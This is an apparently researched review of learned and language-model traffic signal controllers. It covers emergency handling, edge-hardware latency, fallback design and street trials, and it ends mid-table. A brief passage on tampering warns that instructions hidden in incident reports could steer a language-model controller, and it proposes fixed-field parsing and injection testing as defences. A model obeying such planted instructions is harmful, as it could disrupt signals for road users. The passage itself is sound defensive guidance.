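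Similarly, in the marathon scenario, a green for east–west traffic suits the runners if police are keeping cars away, but is dangerous if they are not. In the scenario with the struck pedestrian, many engineers would want every signal red until help arrives, but the model has to pick one of four phases, none of which is all-red. It also cannot request more information or pass the decision to an operator.

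A program that always answered "north–south through" would be right on six of the ten published examples. If the other 190 are as unevenly distributed, the fair baseline for the 0.85 score is closer to 0.6 than to the 0.25 expected from random choice. Zou and colleagues could settle this by publishing how often each phase is the correct answer.

The score measures agreement with past decisions when the model is given an accurate report. Nobody simulated the answers to see whether they would shorten a queue or endanger anyone. A list of the 30 errors would be more useful to a safety engineer than the average. Each question also covers only one decision, while a real incident needs dozens as the queue grows, the police arrive and the lane reopens. In the street trial, experts supervised the model's responses to live incidents.

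In the second test, Zou and colleagues made 5% of the traffic in one Hangzhou dataset emergency vehicles, or about 150 an hour across 16 intersections. The emergency vehicles' average travel time was 216 seconds with Traffic-R1, 223 with DeepSeek-R1 and 288 with max-pressure control. Their average waiting time was 8.0 seconds with Traffic-R1 and 21.9 with max-pressure control. Max-pressure control could not tell emergency vehicles from other traffic, so the comparison mainly shows the value of knowing where the emergency vehicles are. The published comparison also omits how the priority affected the other 95% of vehicles.

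### Cameras and language models

A camera can show a barrier or an ambulance before anyone has reported it. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses camera images to switch between two controllers. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the view from each approach, and a language model uses the descriptions to classify the situation as routine or unusual. In routine situations, a small network trained with PPO picks the phase. If there is an ambulance or something else unusual, three language-model steps choose the phase instead. The first rearranges the descriptions by phase, the second picks a phase and the third checks that it is available. If the check keeps failing, the small network picks the phase.

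In ReasonLight, the small network proposes a phase at every decision, and a language model compares the proposal with the camera descriptions and sensor readings, then keeps it or replaces it with another available phase. Both papers present their systems as additions for rare events, but both systems run large models at every decision. VLMLight runs its vision model and its selector each time, and ReasonLight runs all of its components.

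Pang and colleagues tested both systems in simulations of an intersection in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, and a T-junction in Massy, France. The table gives average waiting times in seconds. UniTSA is another learned controller, which receives no information about emergency vehicles.

| Controller | Hong Kong, emergency vehicles | Hong Kong, other vehicles | Massy, emergency vehicles | Massy, other vehicles |
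|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 53.2 | 40.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| Max-pressure | 8.8 | 13.3 | 22.4 | 15.3 |
| UniTSA | 5.2 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| ReasonLight's small network alone | 13.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| VLMLight | 2.6 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| ReasonLight | 1.5 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 12.9 |

Pang and colleagues highlight an 88.7% reduction in emergency vehicles' waiting time, from 13.2 to 1.5 seconds. That figure compares ReasonLight with its own small network alone, under which emergency vehicles waited longer than under UniTSA. Compared with UniTSA, the reduction is 71%, or less than four seconds. Other vehicles waited 11% longer in Hong Kong and 20% longer in Massy than under the small network alone. Most cities would accept that extra delay for the minute in which an ambulance passes.

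VLMLight's results differ between the two papers, which share several authors. Wang and colleagues originally reported that emergency vehicles crossed the Hong Kong network in 13.5 seconds on average. In the later tests they took 32.0 seconds, close to UniTSA's 33.2, and other vehicles also did worse than before. A change of scenario probably doesn't explain the difference, because both papers report identical scores for the fixed timetable and max-pressure control. Wang and colleagues also reported that the effect on ordinary traffic was less than 1% on all their datasets, but their table shows travel times in Hong Kong 4.5% above those of the best controller.

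Pang and colleagues also blocked one approach in Hong Kong for 50 seconds, so its vehicles could not leave even on green. Average waiting time was 20.5 seconds with the small network, 20.2 with VLMLight and 16.7 with ReasonLight. This is direct evidence that a description of the barrier helps. But 50 seconds is less than one cycle at many intersections, while the closure under which deep Q-learning failed on the grid lasted more than 40 minutes of the simulated hour.

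The instructions in ReasonLight's prompt greatly affected how long emergency vehicles waited. They waited 11.3 seconds when the prompt specified only the answer format. Adding priorities, such as serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked movements, cut the wait to 4.7 seconds, and a prescribed order of reasoning cut it to 1.5. Once a camera has recognised an ambulance, an engineer could write "serve the ambulance" as one line of ordinary code, so the vision model is useful for recognising the ambulance. Pang and colleagues do not report how often it missed an ambulance or reported one that wasn't there. VLMLight's simulator did not vary the weather or lighting, so its results are little evidence of how the system would perform in rain at night.

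Virtual Traffic Police, the hybrid in which a language model only adjusts a conventional controller's settings, can reduce max-pressure control's error at a crash by lowering the saturation flow set for the affected road. This correction has to end when the crash clears, or the controller will keep giving the reopened road too little green time. The method suits a half-hour obstruction better than an ambulance that passes in seconds.

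### Emergency pre-emption

Conventional signal controllers already have a function, called emergency pre-emption, that interrupts normal timing to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green. In a common version, the vehicle carries an infrared or radio transmitter, and a receiver at the intersection passes the request to the controller. The controller ends any conflicting green, runs the full yellow and all-red, and holds a green for the vehicle's approach until the vehicle has passed. Then it returns to normal timing.

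None of the tests of Traffic-R1, VLMLight or ReasonLight includes pre-emption as a baseline. The tests compare a system that has information about the ambulance with systems that don't, so they cannot show whether a city that already uses pre-emption would benefit from these systems.

VLMLight takes 11.5 seconds to decide when it uses all its language-model steps, and ReasonLight takes about 4. Wang and colleagues consider 11.5 seconds acceptable because it fits within a 10-second minimum green plus 3 seconds of yellow. In both published algorithms, however, the simulated clock pauses while the models run, so the measured waiting times do not appear to include the delay.

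Suppose an ambulance approaches on Main Street at 44 feet per second while Oak Street has a green. The table shows how far away the system has to recognise the ambulance for Main Street's green to start as it arrives. The table assumes a pre-emption request takes no time to process and a model can work during a minimum green.

| System | Oak Street's minimum green is over | Oak Street's 10-second minimum has just begun |
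|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | 229 feet | 669 feet |
| ReasonLight | 405 feet | 669 feet |
| VLMLight | 734 feet | 734 feet |

Cars already waiting on Main Street need time to get out of the way, which adds to every figure. A pedestrian who has just started to cross also adds to every figure, unless the city allows the controller to shorten the crossing time. A transmitter on the emergency vehicle can reach a receiver more than a thousand feet away and identifies the vehicle with certainty. At that distance, an ambulance may take up only a few pixels in a camera image and be partly hidden by a truck.

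Pre-emption also keeps the light green until the emergency vehicle has gone through. A language model selects the signal again at every step, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will keep selecting green for that vehicle.

Cameras can detect an ambulance from another county that carries no compatible transmitter, and they can show that the road beyond the green light is blocked. A vision model could therefore send a request to the existing pre-emption function and leave the rest to the controller. The main risk would then be false requests, because each one interrupts traffic on the other street for no reason.

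If pre-emption overrides the learned controller, the policy doesn't need to recognise emergency vehicles, but it must handle the traffic conditions that follow. After a 40-second pre-emption for Main Street, for example, Oak Street may have a long queue and several pedestrians who missed their turn to cross, in a combination that never occurred in training. A city can test this with little effort by adding pre-emption to the simulation at random times and comparing how long each movement takes to recover under the learned controller and the city's current one.

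## Running the model at the roadside

A learned controller needs current data, a computer fast enough to process them and a connection that sends its commands to the signals. Any of these can fail even when the model works correctly. Where a city puts the computer affects how quickly the model can respond and how many intersections lose it when the computer or its connection fails.

### Cabinet, roadside computer or central server

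The model can run in the signal cabinet at Main Street and Oak Street, on a computer beside the controller. When a car stops over a wire loop, a detector card in the cabinet registers it and the model's program updates its count. The model picks a phase, and a short cable carries the request to the controller, which applies the minimum green times and clearance intervals. All of this happens inside the cabinet, so a network failure doesn't stop the model. However, the computer has to be small, cheap, and able to work in summer heat.

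A larger roadside computer can serve several intersections and process video. Zou and colleagues used roadside cameras with a program that finds and classifies vehicles, and added radar to measure each vehicle's distance from the intersection. Another program turns the results into vehicle counts for each movement. The model picks a phase for each intersection, and the computer sends requests for those phases to the cabinets by cable or radio.

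A central server receives the counts and sends back phase requests over the city's network. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of obstacles to using learned controllers on streets, describes a common three-level arrangement in which a control centre sets policy, a field master coordinates a small group of intersections and synchronises their clocks, and local controllers run the signals. It cites an estimate that 90% of American signal systems work this way.

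To compare time budgets, suppose that reading the sensors takes 1 second, and that checking the answer and passing it to the controller takes another 0.5 seconds. Messages add 0.1 seconds for a nearby roadside computer and 0.5 seconds for a central server. The rest of the interval is available to the model:

| Time between decisions | Cabinet | Roadside computer | Central server |
|---|---|---|---|
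| 5 seconds | 3.5 s | 3.4 s | 3.0 s |
| 10 seconds | 8.5 s | 8.4 s | 8.0 s |
| 15 seconds | 13.5 s | 13.4 s | 13.0 s |

Network delay takes up little of the available time, so a central server with a powerful graphics processor can easily be the fastest place to run a large model.

An average answer time does not show whether a model reliably meets its deadline. Zhang and colleagues timed models that run on their suppliers' servers. One of them, GLM 5.3 Flash, typically answered in 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, but on its slowest network 5% of the answers took more than 3.5 seconds. At one decision every 5 seconds, that is about 36 late answers an hour. They also called the model for one intersection at a time, so four typical calls would take 5 to 6 seconds and miss the deadline too. These delays did not affect their traffic scores because the simulator waited for every answer. *Program Distillation*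 (2026) cites research on this limitation of simulators.

A server can save time by handling several intersections together. According to the review *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026), the 13-billion-parameter version of LLMLight, running on four data-centre graphics processors, took 3.5 seconds for one request and 5.3 seconds for ten at once. Even on that hardware, the ten answers would come too late for a 5-second interval.

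### Connecting an algorithm to real controllers

*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team mostly from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) connected a cloud program to four intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The program used predictive control with no learned component, but a learned controller on a central server would need the same connections.

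Fish-eye cameras above the intersections counted vehicles, and the mapping company TomTom supplied speeds on the motorway ramps. The cloud program averaged the last five minutes of data and calculated how to divide the green time. A separate program fetched the new timings, checked that they were valid for the controllers and passed them to a server from Siemens, the controllers' manufacturer. That server sent the timings to the controllers using NTCIP, the standard American protocol. The system then waited four minutes and started again.

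By the end of each four-minute wait, the timings depended partly on traffic from nine minutes earlier. That delay is acceptable for gradually adjusting green times but far too long for choosing a phase every 10 seconds.

Much of the work came before the experiment. The city had to upgrade the controllers' software from version 3 to version 5. The team drew several virtual detectors on each lane in the camera images and plotted each one's vehicle count against the share of time it was occupied. A good detector gives a clear curve, because the flow rises as a road fills and falls when it jams. The team used the detectors with the clearest curves. Where no detector was good enough, the program used a constant based on past traffic, so it could not respond to a crash on that road.

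The program ran for two hours around noon on four days in June 2021. Between noon and 1 p.m., total delay was 8% to 30% lower than in the week before and 17% to 32% lower than in the week after. Vehicle data from another source showed an overall reduction of 45%, so the true size of the reduction is uncertain. The test was also short, and traffic was still changing after the pandemic shutdowns.

Engineers watched the cameras and controllers throughout, and the team restored the old timings after each session. Wang and colleagues describe no automatic fallback and say that running the program around the clock would need more work. A city cannot have a research team watch every intersection at all hours, so it needs an automatic fallback.

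### Can Traffic-R1 run on a small device?

The Traffic-R1 abstract states that the model supports real-time use on "mobile-class chips", but in the street trial it ran on a central server with a 24 GB graphics card. Its answers averaged 437 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time, and took less than 2 seconds on average. Zou and colleagues say that the model can run on low-power devices without a graphics processor after quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits). They publish no measurements of this, and the 2026 review lists Traffic-R1's speed on edge devices and its worst-case delay as unmeasured.

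Memory is the easier part of the claim to check. There are eight bits in a byte, so 3 billion parameters need:

16 bits: 3 billion × 2 bytes = 6 GB

4 bits: 3 billion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 GB

These figures cover only the weights. In *Offline AI Modules* (2026), a 16-bit model with about 2 billion parameters used 10.7 GB of memory, at least twice the size of its weights, on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer. Quantisation also saves less memory than expected if some parts of the model stay at higher precision. At 4 bits, the navigation model in *EdgeVLN* (2026) shrank from 16.1 to 7.7 GB, about half its original size rather than a quarter. Even with this extra memory use, a 4-bit Traffic-R1 would probably fit on a device with 8 GB.

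Speed is a bigger problem. Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud to Edge*, timed a different 3-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2, at 4 bits on several small computers. At the speeds they measured, an answer as long as Traffic-R1's would take this long:

| Device | Power | Tokens per second | Time for 437 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 11 W | 0.14 | 52 minutes |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI accelerator | 6 W | 1.01 | 7 minutes |
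| Jetson Orin Nano, main processor only | 12–13 W | 4.3 | 102 seconds |
| Jetson Orin Nano, graphics processor | 12–13 W | 6.31 | 69 seconds |

The fastest of these is more than four times too slow for a decision every 15 seconds. Better software could help, but memory bandwidth also limits speed. A language model normally reads all its weights from memory for every token, and the Orin Nano can read at most 102 GB per second. With 1.5 GB of weights, that allows at most 68 tokens per second. Generating 437 tokens would therefore take at least 6.4 seconds, which might fit a 10-second interval but not a 5-second one.

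The server is also surprisingly fast. Writing 437 tokens in 2 seconds at 16 bits means reading 6 GB of weights about 218 times a second, or 1,300 GB per second. That is probably more than a 24 GB card of that generation can manage. The trial may therefore have already used a quantised model, or calculated the average from several requests processed together.

The claim that Traffic-R1 can run on edge devices would be more realistic if its answers were shorter. Renney and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens in their test, and the first token took about 3 seconds on the Orin Nano's graphics processor. At the same speed, a ten-token answer that only names a phase would take a little over 4 seconds, although Traffic-R1's longer input would add to this. But Zou and colleagues trained the model to reason in writing before it chooses a phase, and they have not reported how well it chooses without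 that reasoning.

Long answers also use more energy. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 1.17 joules per token on consumer hardware for Qwen2.5-3B, the model family and size on which Traffic-R1 is built. A 437-token answer would take about 510 joules. At one answer every 15 seconds, that averages 34 watts per intersection.

### Measurements on small hardware

Very few published studies measure signal-control models on embedded hardware, and *TinyLight* is the clearest example. It starts with a large network that can use about 40 kinds of traffic data, and training removes most of the network's connections. The final model uses two kinds of data and takes up 4 KB. It runs on a chip that costs less than $5 and has 2 KB of working memory, and it produces an output within 0.1 seconds.

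In the CityFlow simulator, TinyLight's travel times were 3% to 21% shorter than max-pressure control's on all six road networks tested. MPLight had a shorter travel time than TinyLight on one of them, in Jinan (297 seconds compared with 311). MPLight would need more than 1.5 seconds on the same chip, which could still be fast enough for a decision every 5 seconds. Because the tests were simulated, they show that the model fits on the chip but not how it performs in a real cabinet.

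Most small networks do not need such extreme compression. The roughly 45,000 weights in Kwesiga and colleagues' controller take up only 180 KB at 32 bits each. It is practical to run models this small in the cabinet, and quantising them brings little benefit.

For language-model controllers, nobody seems to have published latency, power and accuracy after quantisation on roadside hardware. Results from other tasks show what can go wrong. *EdgeVLN* tested its navigation model on a Jetson Orin NX:

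| Version | Success rate | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, partly read from storage | 57.7% | 14.0 s |
| 8 bits | 57.0% | Ran out of memory after 8 steps |
| 4 bits, INT4 format | 57.5% | 21.2 s |
| 4 bits, NF4 format | 57.2% | 1.1 s |
| 4 bits, IQ4_NL format | 57.3% | 0.7 s |

Accuracy hardly changed, but one 4-bit format was about 30 times slower than another. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) explains that some hardware must convert 4-bit weights back to a larger format before using them. The conversion also needs extra memory, and the Jetson Orin Nano kept running out of it. A supplier who says only that a model "runs at 4 bits" has therefore not shown that it runs fast enough or for long enough.

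Smaller policies may be more sensitive to rounding. In *QuaRL* (2019), reinforcement-learned policies for games and robots generally performed as well when quantised to as few as 5 or 6 bits, but got worse below that. A city can test for this by running thousands of recorded traffic situations through the original and quantised models and comparing their choices. It should examine incidents and quiet side streets separately, since errors there could barely change the average.

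Some language models respond quickly on very small devices. *BitRL* (2026) reports a typical delay of under 25 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, with 682 MB of memory. The model reads a short description in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. The chip stayed at 49 °C, compared with 68 °C when running the 16-bit version. In a hot cabinet, that difference could keep the processor from slowing down to prevent heat damage.

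In *EvoSignal* (2026), a language model writes an ordinary control program in advance, and only that program runs at the intersection. The program needs no graphics processor, and engineers can read it before they install it. *SIGMA* uses a language model during operation, but only to interpret emergency instructions. Of seven models tested on 200 instructions, the most accurate had 7 billion parameters. The smaller ones were generally faster but made more mistakes.

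### How the fallback plan takes over

The controller should store the fallback plan, so that the plan works without the model, the network or the server. The rules that protect road users should also stay outside the model. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) puts these rules in a separate logic unit, which can keep working if the model stops.

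If the model fails while Main Street is green, the controller stops accepting its requests and cancels any "hold" command still in force. The controller completes the minimum green and any pedestrian crossing time, then gives the normal 5.2-second clearance interval before it starts the next phase. It also places a call for every movement, because the model may have left somebody waiting on Oak Street, and it alerts the operator.

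Actuated control is usually the best fallback if the detectors still work. If they have failed, the controller needs a fixed-time plan that includes pedestrian crossings in every cycle. When the model recovers, it should run without errors for perhaps ten minutes before it takes over again. Otherwise an intermittent fault, such as a loose cable, could make the intersection switch repeatedly between the model and the fallback.

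### Missing and biased detection

Loops are accurate and work in any weather, but they wear out. Chen, Fang and Sadeh note that cameras and radar lose accuracy in bad weather, and that cameras also do worse at night.

A program can find a dead detector by comparing its counts with normal traffic. Suppose Oak Street usually has 60 vehicles an hour at 8 a.m. and 2 an hour at 3 a.m. Half an hour without a vehicle is almost impossible in the morning, but at night it happens by chance about 37% of the time. The time allowed without a vehicle before an alarm therefore has to depend on the hour. If one detector fails, the controller can give the movement it serves a fixed green in every cycle. If several fail, the controller should switch to the fixed-time plan.

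Biased data are harder to notice because the readings look normal. Suppose a detector well before the intersection counts 40 vehicles entering an empty approach on Main Street, and the stop-line detector counts 25 leaving. There should be 15 vehicles in between. If the camera reports 6, one of the three devices is wrong. Surtrac, a conventional adaptive system, uses a similar comparison to correct underestimated queues. According to Chen and colleagues, its developers were less concerned about overestimates, which only give a movement extra time. If the counts disagree for several cycles, the controller should stop using the model until a technician has checked the detectors.

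This comparison fails if fog affects every camera in the same way. A weather sensor or a single reliable loop detector can provide an independent check.

### Stale data

Old readings can be more dangerous than missing ones, because the model treats them as current. Suppose the last message is 20 seconds old and shows 12 vehicles on Main Street's two through lanes, and the light has been green ever since. The two lanes can clear about 20 vehicles in that time, so the queue has probably gone, but the model may still keep the light green for it.

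Every reading should carry a timestamp from when it was measured, and the program should reject readings older than a set limit, such as 10 seconds. This works only if all the clocks agree. A frozen camera can also keep sending the same image with new timestamps, so the program should check that the counts change after a few signal changes. If fresh data do not arrive within one or two decisions, the fallback plan should start.

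### Lost communication

Chen and colleagues report that agencies told researchers weak communication signals often delay or lose data. A program can detect a broken link by sending a short message every second. The controller might ignore one missing message but start the fallback plan after five in a row.

If the connection fails, a model running in the roadside cabinet loses only the data from neighbouring intersections, and it can continue alone if its training included that situation. Chen and colleagues describe a design that uses the neighbours' data from the previous step, which makes it less sensitive to delays. When a central server loses its connection, every intersection it controls needs its fallback plan at once. Those plans should share a cycle length and use synchronised clocks, so that vehicles leaving one intersection on green still reach the next on green.

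### Late answers

Each request to the model needs a number and a deadline. Suppose the program sends request 41 for a phase with a 13-second deadline, but the answer arrives after 17 seconds, when the program has already sent request 42. The number lets the program recognize the late answer and discard it. Otherwise, the program could mistake it for the answer to request 42 and serve a queue that has already gone.

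The simplest response to one late answer is to keep the current green, provided it has not reached its maximum. If answers kept coming late, this would hold the other street at red, so the fallback plan should start after two or three in a row. The program should treat unreadable answers the same way. The 2026 review describes iLLM-TSC, a system that tries up to three times to get a usable answer and, if it fails, uses the choice of a small learned controller. Those attempts also have to fit within the deadline.

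### Crashed programs

A watchdog timer can detect a crash. The program has to reset the timer regularly, and if it doesn't, separate hardware restarts the computer. It should reset the timer only after the model has produced a valid decision. Otherwise, another part of the program could keep resetting the timer while the model is stuck.

Loading a language model takes time, so the fallback plan should start before the restart. The speeds that Renney and colleagues report do not include this loading time. After several crashes in an hour, the device should stay off until somebody finds the cause. The 8-bit version of the *EdgeVLN* model ran out of memory after eight steps, so a short demonstration is poor evidence of reliability. The supplier should run the complete system for several weeks, including hot days, before it controls traffic.

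### Defences against tampering

An attacker who changes sensor data or gains access to a controller can cause many of the same failures. The conflict monitor would still react to conflicting greens, but the attacker could create long queues or put an intersection out of service.

Signal equipment should be on a separate network, with encrypted connections and different credentials for every device. If one device is stolen, the city can cancel its credentials without changing the others. In Chattanooga, the camera data were available only inside the city's network, and the cloud program required an authorised key. Locked cabinets and door alarms make theft harder, and encrypted storage makes a stolen device less useful.

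The model's account should only have permission to request phases. Changes to clearance intervals or to the list of conflicting movements should require a separate account and a second person's approval. The checks for biased and stale data also help against false readings, especially when the sensors don't share a network or a supplier.

Language-model controllers need an additional defence, because incident reports enter the model as text and could contain instructions. A program can reduce each report to fixed fields, such as street, lane and incident type, and reject anything else. The 2026 review recommends testing whether instructions hidden in these reports can trigger unauthorised actions.

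### Updates and version records

A central server needs only one update, but a faulty update affects every intersection immediately. With edge devices, a city can start with one intersection, watch it for a week, then update ten more before the rest. But if 0.5% of updates fail in a city with 1,000 devices, five intersections will be left with an old or broken version, and a technician may have to visit each one.

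Each device should check an update's digital signature before accepting it, to confirm that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it. The device should install the update at a quiet hour, while the fallback plan runs the signals. It should keep the previous version and return to it automatically if the new one fails its tests.

The version record should include the model, its quantisation format, the software that runs it, the wording of its input, the detector map, the phase list and the controller's own software version. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, describing the same traffic differently made waits far longer, so even a small change of wording needs a new version number. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should forbid changes without notice.

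These parts must also be restored together. Suppose an update adds a pedestrian phase at position 3 in the list and moves Oak Street's green to position 4. If a technician restores the old model but not the old list, the model will request position 3 for Oak Street and the pedestrian phase will run instead. Intersections that exchange messages also need compatible versions, so the city should update or restore them as a group. The logs should record the version and data behind every decision, and any switch to the fallback plan, so that engineers can trace a bad decision to its cause.

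## Results from real streets

In 2022, Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in the abstract of their review that signal controllers based on reinforcement learning "have never been deployed", which they qualified in the main text with "to our knowledge". A British company says it had by then been running such a controller in Greater Manchester for more than two years.

Their search method probably explains the omission. They searched Google Scholar for surveys of reinforcement learning in signal control and followed the surveys' citations. They also searched for accounts of street deployments, but only of systems that do not use reinforcement learning. Neither search was likely to find a commercial trial known mainly from press releases and trade magazines. The statement was closer to the truth as a description of academic research. Even in March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues wrote that several problems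 still had to be solved before learned control would be ready for the street, including simplified signal timings and too little testing under changing demand.

### Greater Manchester and Cambridge

The British company VivaCity makes roadside sensors that recognise different kinds of road user, and says its Smart Junctions system controls signals through reinforcement learning. According to the trade magazine ITS International, the first junction went live on Manchester's Inner Ring Road in January 2020, and two adjacent ones followed mid-year. By September the system was controlling all three at once. A later VivaCity brochure, *Green-light the future*, lists simultaneous control of five junctions and "continuous unsupervised control", which is much more authority than Traffic-R1 had in its street trial.

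The company reports that journey times through a junction fell by 23% on average, and the brochure attributes the figure to a single junction. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, an extract from the project's conference paper in Highways News, gives a best-case improvement of "up to 30%" over existing systems. Both figures come from the supplier, and their significance depends on how well the existing signals were timed. Lockdowns sharply reduced traffic on British roads in 2020 and it returned unevenly, so a comparison between different months could mostly reflect the pandemic's effect on traffic.

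Cambridge was a harder test because the baseline was MOVA, a British system that uses detectors to decide when to end each green, and engineers had recently recalibrated it. In a statement published by Connecting Cambridgeshire, VivaCity's chief executive said that the learned system gave motor traffic "similar journey times". A supplier has no reason to understate its results, so this is fairly good evidence that the advantage over a well-tuned conventional system was small or absent. This also matches simulations, where a better baseline removes much of the apparent gain.

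He added that the pilot detected pedestrians and cyclists better than traditional equipment does. That is useful to cities that want to give them priority, but the improvement comes from the sensors, and a conventional controller could use the same detections.

### DALI in Richardson, Texas

A trial in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, has a much more detailed public record. *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020) describes DALI, a system that controlled three intersections on Waterview Parkway.

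DALI is mainly a predictive controller. Each intersection has its own program, which sends neighbouring intersections a forecast of which vehicles will arrive and when. The program lists possible timing plans, estimates the total delay under each and carries out the best one. Reinforcement learning only adjusts three thresholds: how heavy traffic must be before a phase counts as congested, how long that must last, and how many other intersections the program consults before changing the timings.

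DALI controlled the lights only indirectly, through the city's controllers. These ran in actuated mode, in which a phase gets a green if it has a vehicle waiting and no other phase does. To request a green for a phase, DALI switched on that phase's simulated detector and switched off all the others. The controllers still applied their own safety timings.

Torabi and colleagues ran DALI for 260 hours, then switched it off and measured the city's usual system, which works like SCATS, for another 260. Average delay per vehicle was 27.94 seconds under the usual system and 16.73 under DALI, a reduction of 40%. However, the two periods contained different mixtures of days:

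| | DALI | City's usual system |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday hours | 142 | 189 |
| Weekend hours | 118 | 71 |
| Weekend share | 45% | 27% |

Lighter weekend traffic makes DALI's overall average look better, but it cannot explain most of the difference, because delay also fell within each type of period. Delay fell from 43.2 to 24.4 seconds, or 44%, at weekday peaks, and by about 31% on weekdays outside the peaks, which was the smallest reduction.

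A bigger problem is that all the DALI hours came first, so any change in traffic over the three weeks affects the comparison. Roadworks also changed the layout of one intersection while DALI was running. The published savings estimate of $65,550 contains an arithmetic error, since its inputs multiply to $56,550.

Reinforcement learning probably contributed little to the 40% reduction. Reductions were especially large at night and at weekends, when DALI could detect an approaching car and turn the light green before it arrived. The learned thresholds deal with congestion, which is rare at those times.

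### Two projects that stayed in simulation

Müller and colleagues designed their controller for street use at the intersection in Lemgo, Germany. But their published results, and the later ones by Müller and Sabatelli, come from the simulator.

Carnegie Mellon University worked with Econolite, a large American supplier of signal equipment, on a project that the US Transportation Research Board lists as completed, with funding of $200,000. The final report, *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, describes a simulation of 36 intersections in Strongsville, Ohio, but no street trial. Fang and Sadeh matched the simulation to minute-by-minute vehicle counts in each lane and used it to compare the city's current timings with a learned controller and with a simple rule that greedily picks a phase. The learned controller brought "meaningful improvements" over the current timings, but they give no figure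 and do not say whether it beat the simple rule.

This project produced the 2022 review, and its final report reprints the review's claim that nobody had deployed such controllers. The report's introduction says only that learned policies "are not widely deployed", which is easier to defend.

### Traffic-R1 in a Chinese city

The most detailed trial of a language-model controller is Zou and colleagues' trial of Traffic-R1. The system covers 10 connected intersections in a central commercial district of an unnamed city. The intersections are 600 to 800 metres apart and together serve more than 55,000 vehicles a day. The busiest handles over 21,000.

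The evaluation lasted six weeks, and control of the signals alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and human operators. Zou and colleagues recorded queues on weekdays from 4 p.m. to 7:30 p.m., excluding public holidays.

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | 9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | 4.4% |

The paper's table gives no unit for the queues, so they could be measured in vehicles or metres. The abstract gives a reduction of more than 5% in average queues and 50% in operators' workload, compared with 9.3% and roughly 75% in the trial. The two sets of figures are compatible, but Zou and colleagues do not explain why they chose the lower ones. The abstract also mentions the 55,000 daily drivers in the same sentence as the shorter queues, but the measurements covered only three and a half hours a day, so they do not show what happened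 to drivers in the morning, at night or at weekends.

Alternating the methods by week was a good decision because a slow change, such as traffic growing as a holiday approaches, affects both almost equally, which was not true in Richardson. But six weeks provide only three weeks of each method. Even if Traffic-R1 had the three best weeks, the result would be only moderately convincing. There are 20 ways to choose three weeks out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two methods were equally good and the weeks otherwise interchangeable.

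How convincing the actual result is depends on how much queues normally vary from week to week, which the paper does not report. If s is the standard deviation of the weekly averages, a standard test on three weeks against three needs a difference of at least:

2.78 × s × √(2/3) = 2.27 s

The average queue fell by 3.2, so s would have to be below 1.4, or about 4% of the average. For the maximum queue, which fell by 2.2, s would have to be below 1.0, or 2%. A single week of heavy rain could easily shift queues by more than that. Evenings in the same week share weather and roadworks, so counting 15 evenings for each method instead of three weeks makes the sample look larger than it is. The trial makes it plausible that Traffic-R1 did at least as well as the operators in the evening peak, but it does not establish a 9% improvement.

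The comparison also does not isolate the model's effect. For routine traffic, Traffic-R1 based its plans on a forecast of the next day's flows, which a conventional program made from 30 days of data. If the operators had no such forecast in the weeks they controlled the signals, some of the benefit may come from the forecast. Testing an ordinary timing program with the same forecast would have shown how much.

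### Beijing's programmes in 2026

The largest recent programmes are in Beijing. Since June 2026, 62 intersections in the Chaoyang district have received what officials call a signal-control agent, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). The supplier, Qianfang Technology, describes five cooperating agents that handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. They use navigation apps, roadside video and road-network data, and look for more than 30 kinds of traffic event.

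Official monitoring shows that average delay fell by more than 15% at the main intersections, and by 30% at the best one. Stops on main roads fell by 25.2% after the system began to coordinate green lights at successive intersections. The newspaper's headline claim that stops on Chaoyang Road fell by half refers to a round trip past 58 signals outside peak hours. Drivers on that trip now stop seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19, a fall of about 60%, which is much larger than the official average for main roads.

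In Haidian, another district, 19 intersections use a different system, in which a large AI model analyses traffic and generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. The signals can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds when the intersection is congested. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the 19 intersections. The article contrasts the new system with timings that stay the same all day, which are easy to improve on.

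None of these reports says that the controllers use reinforcement learning. Software can generate 200 plans and pick the best by simulation or simple formulas, and a large AI model need not have learned signal timing by trial and error. The programmes show that Chinese cities are willing to let AI control busy intersections, but their results cannot count as evidence for learned policies unless the suppliers publish how the systems work. In October 2026, *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (People's Daily, 2026) still called Beijing's AI signal control a pilot.

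The official reports on the AI signals also give no crash figures, although the city publishes such figures for other projects. Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) covers both the Haidian system and an ordinary redesign of an intersection in the Xicheng district, which widened the cycle lane and improved the left-turn signals. It reports that accidents fell 30% after the redesign, but says only that travel through the AI pilot area has "clearly improved".

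| Trial | Learned part | Intersections | Authority | Compared with | Crashes in headline results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VivaCity, Greater Manchester | Signal control, according to the supplier | 1, later 3 and 5 | Continuous control | Existing signals | No |
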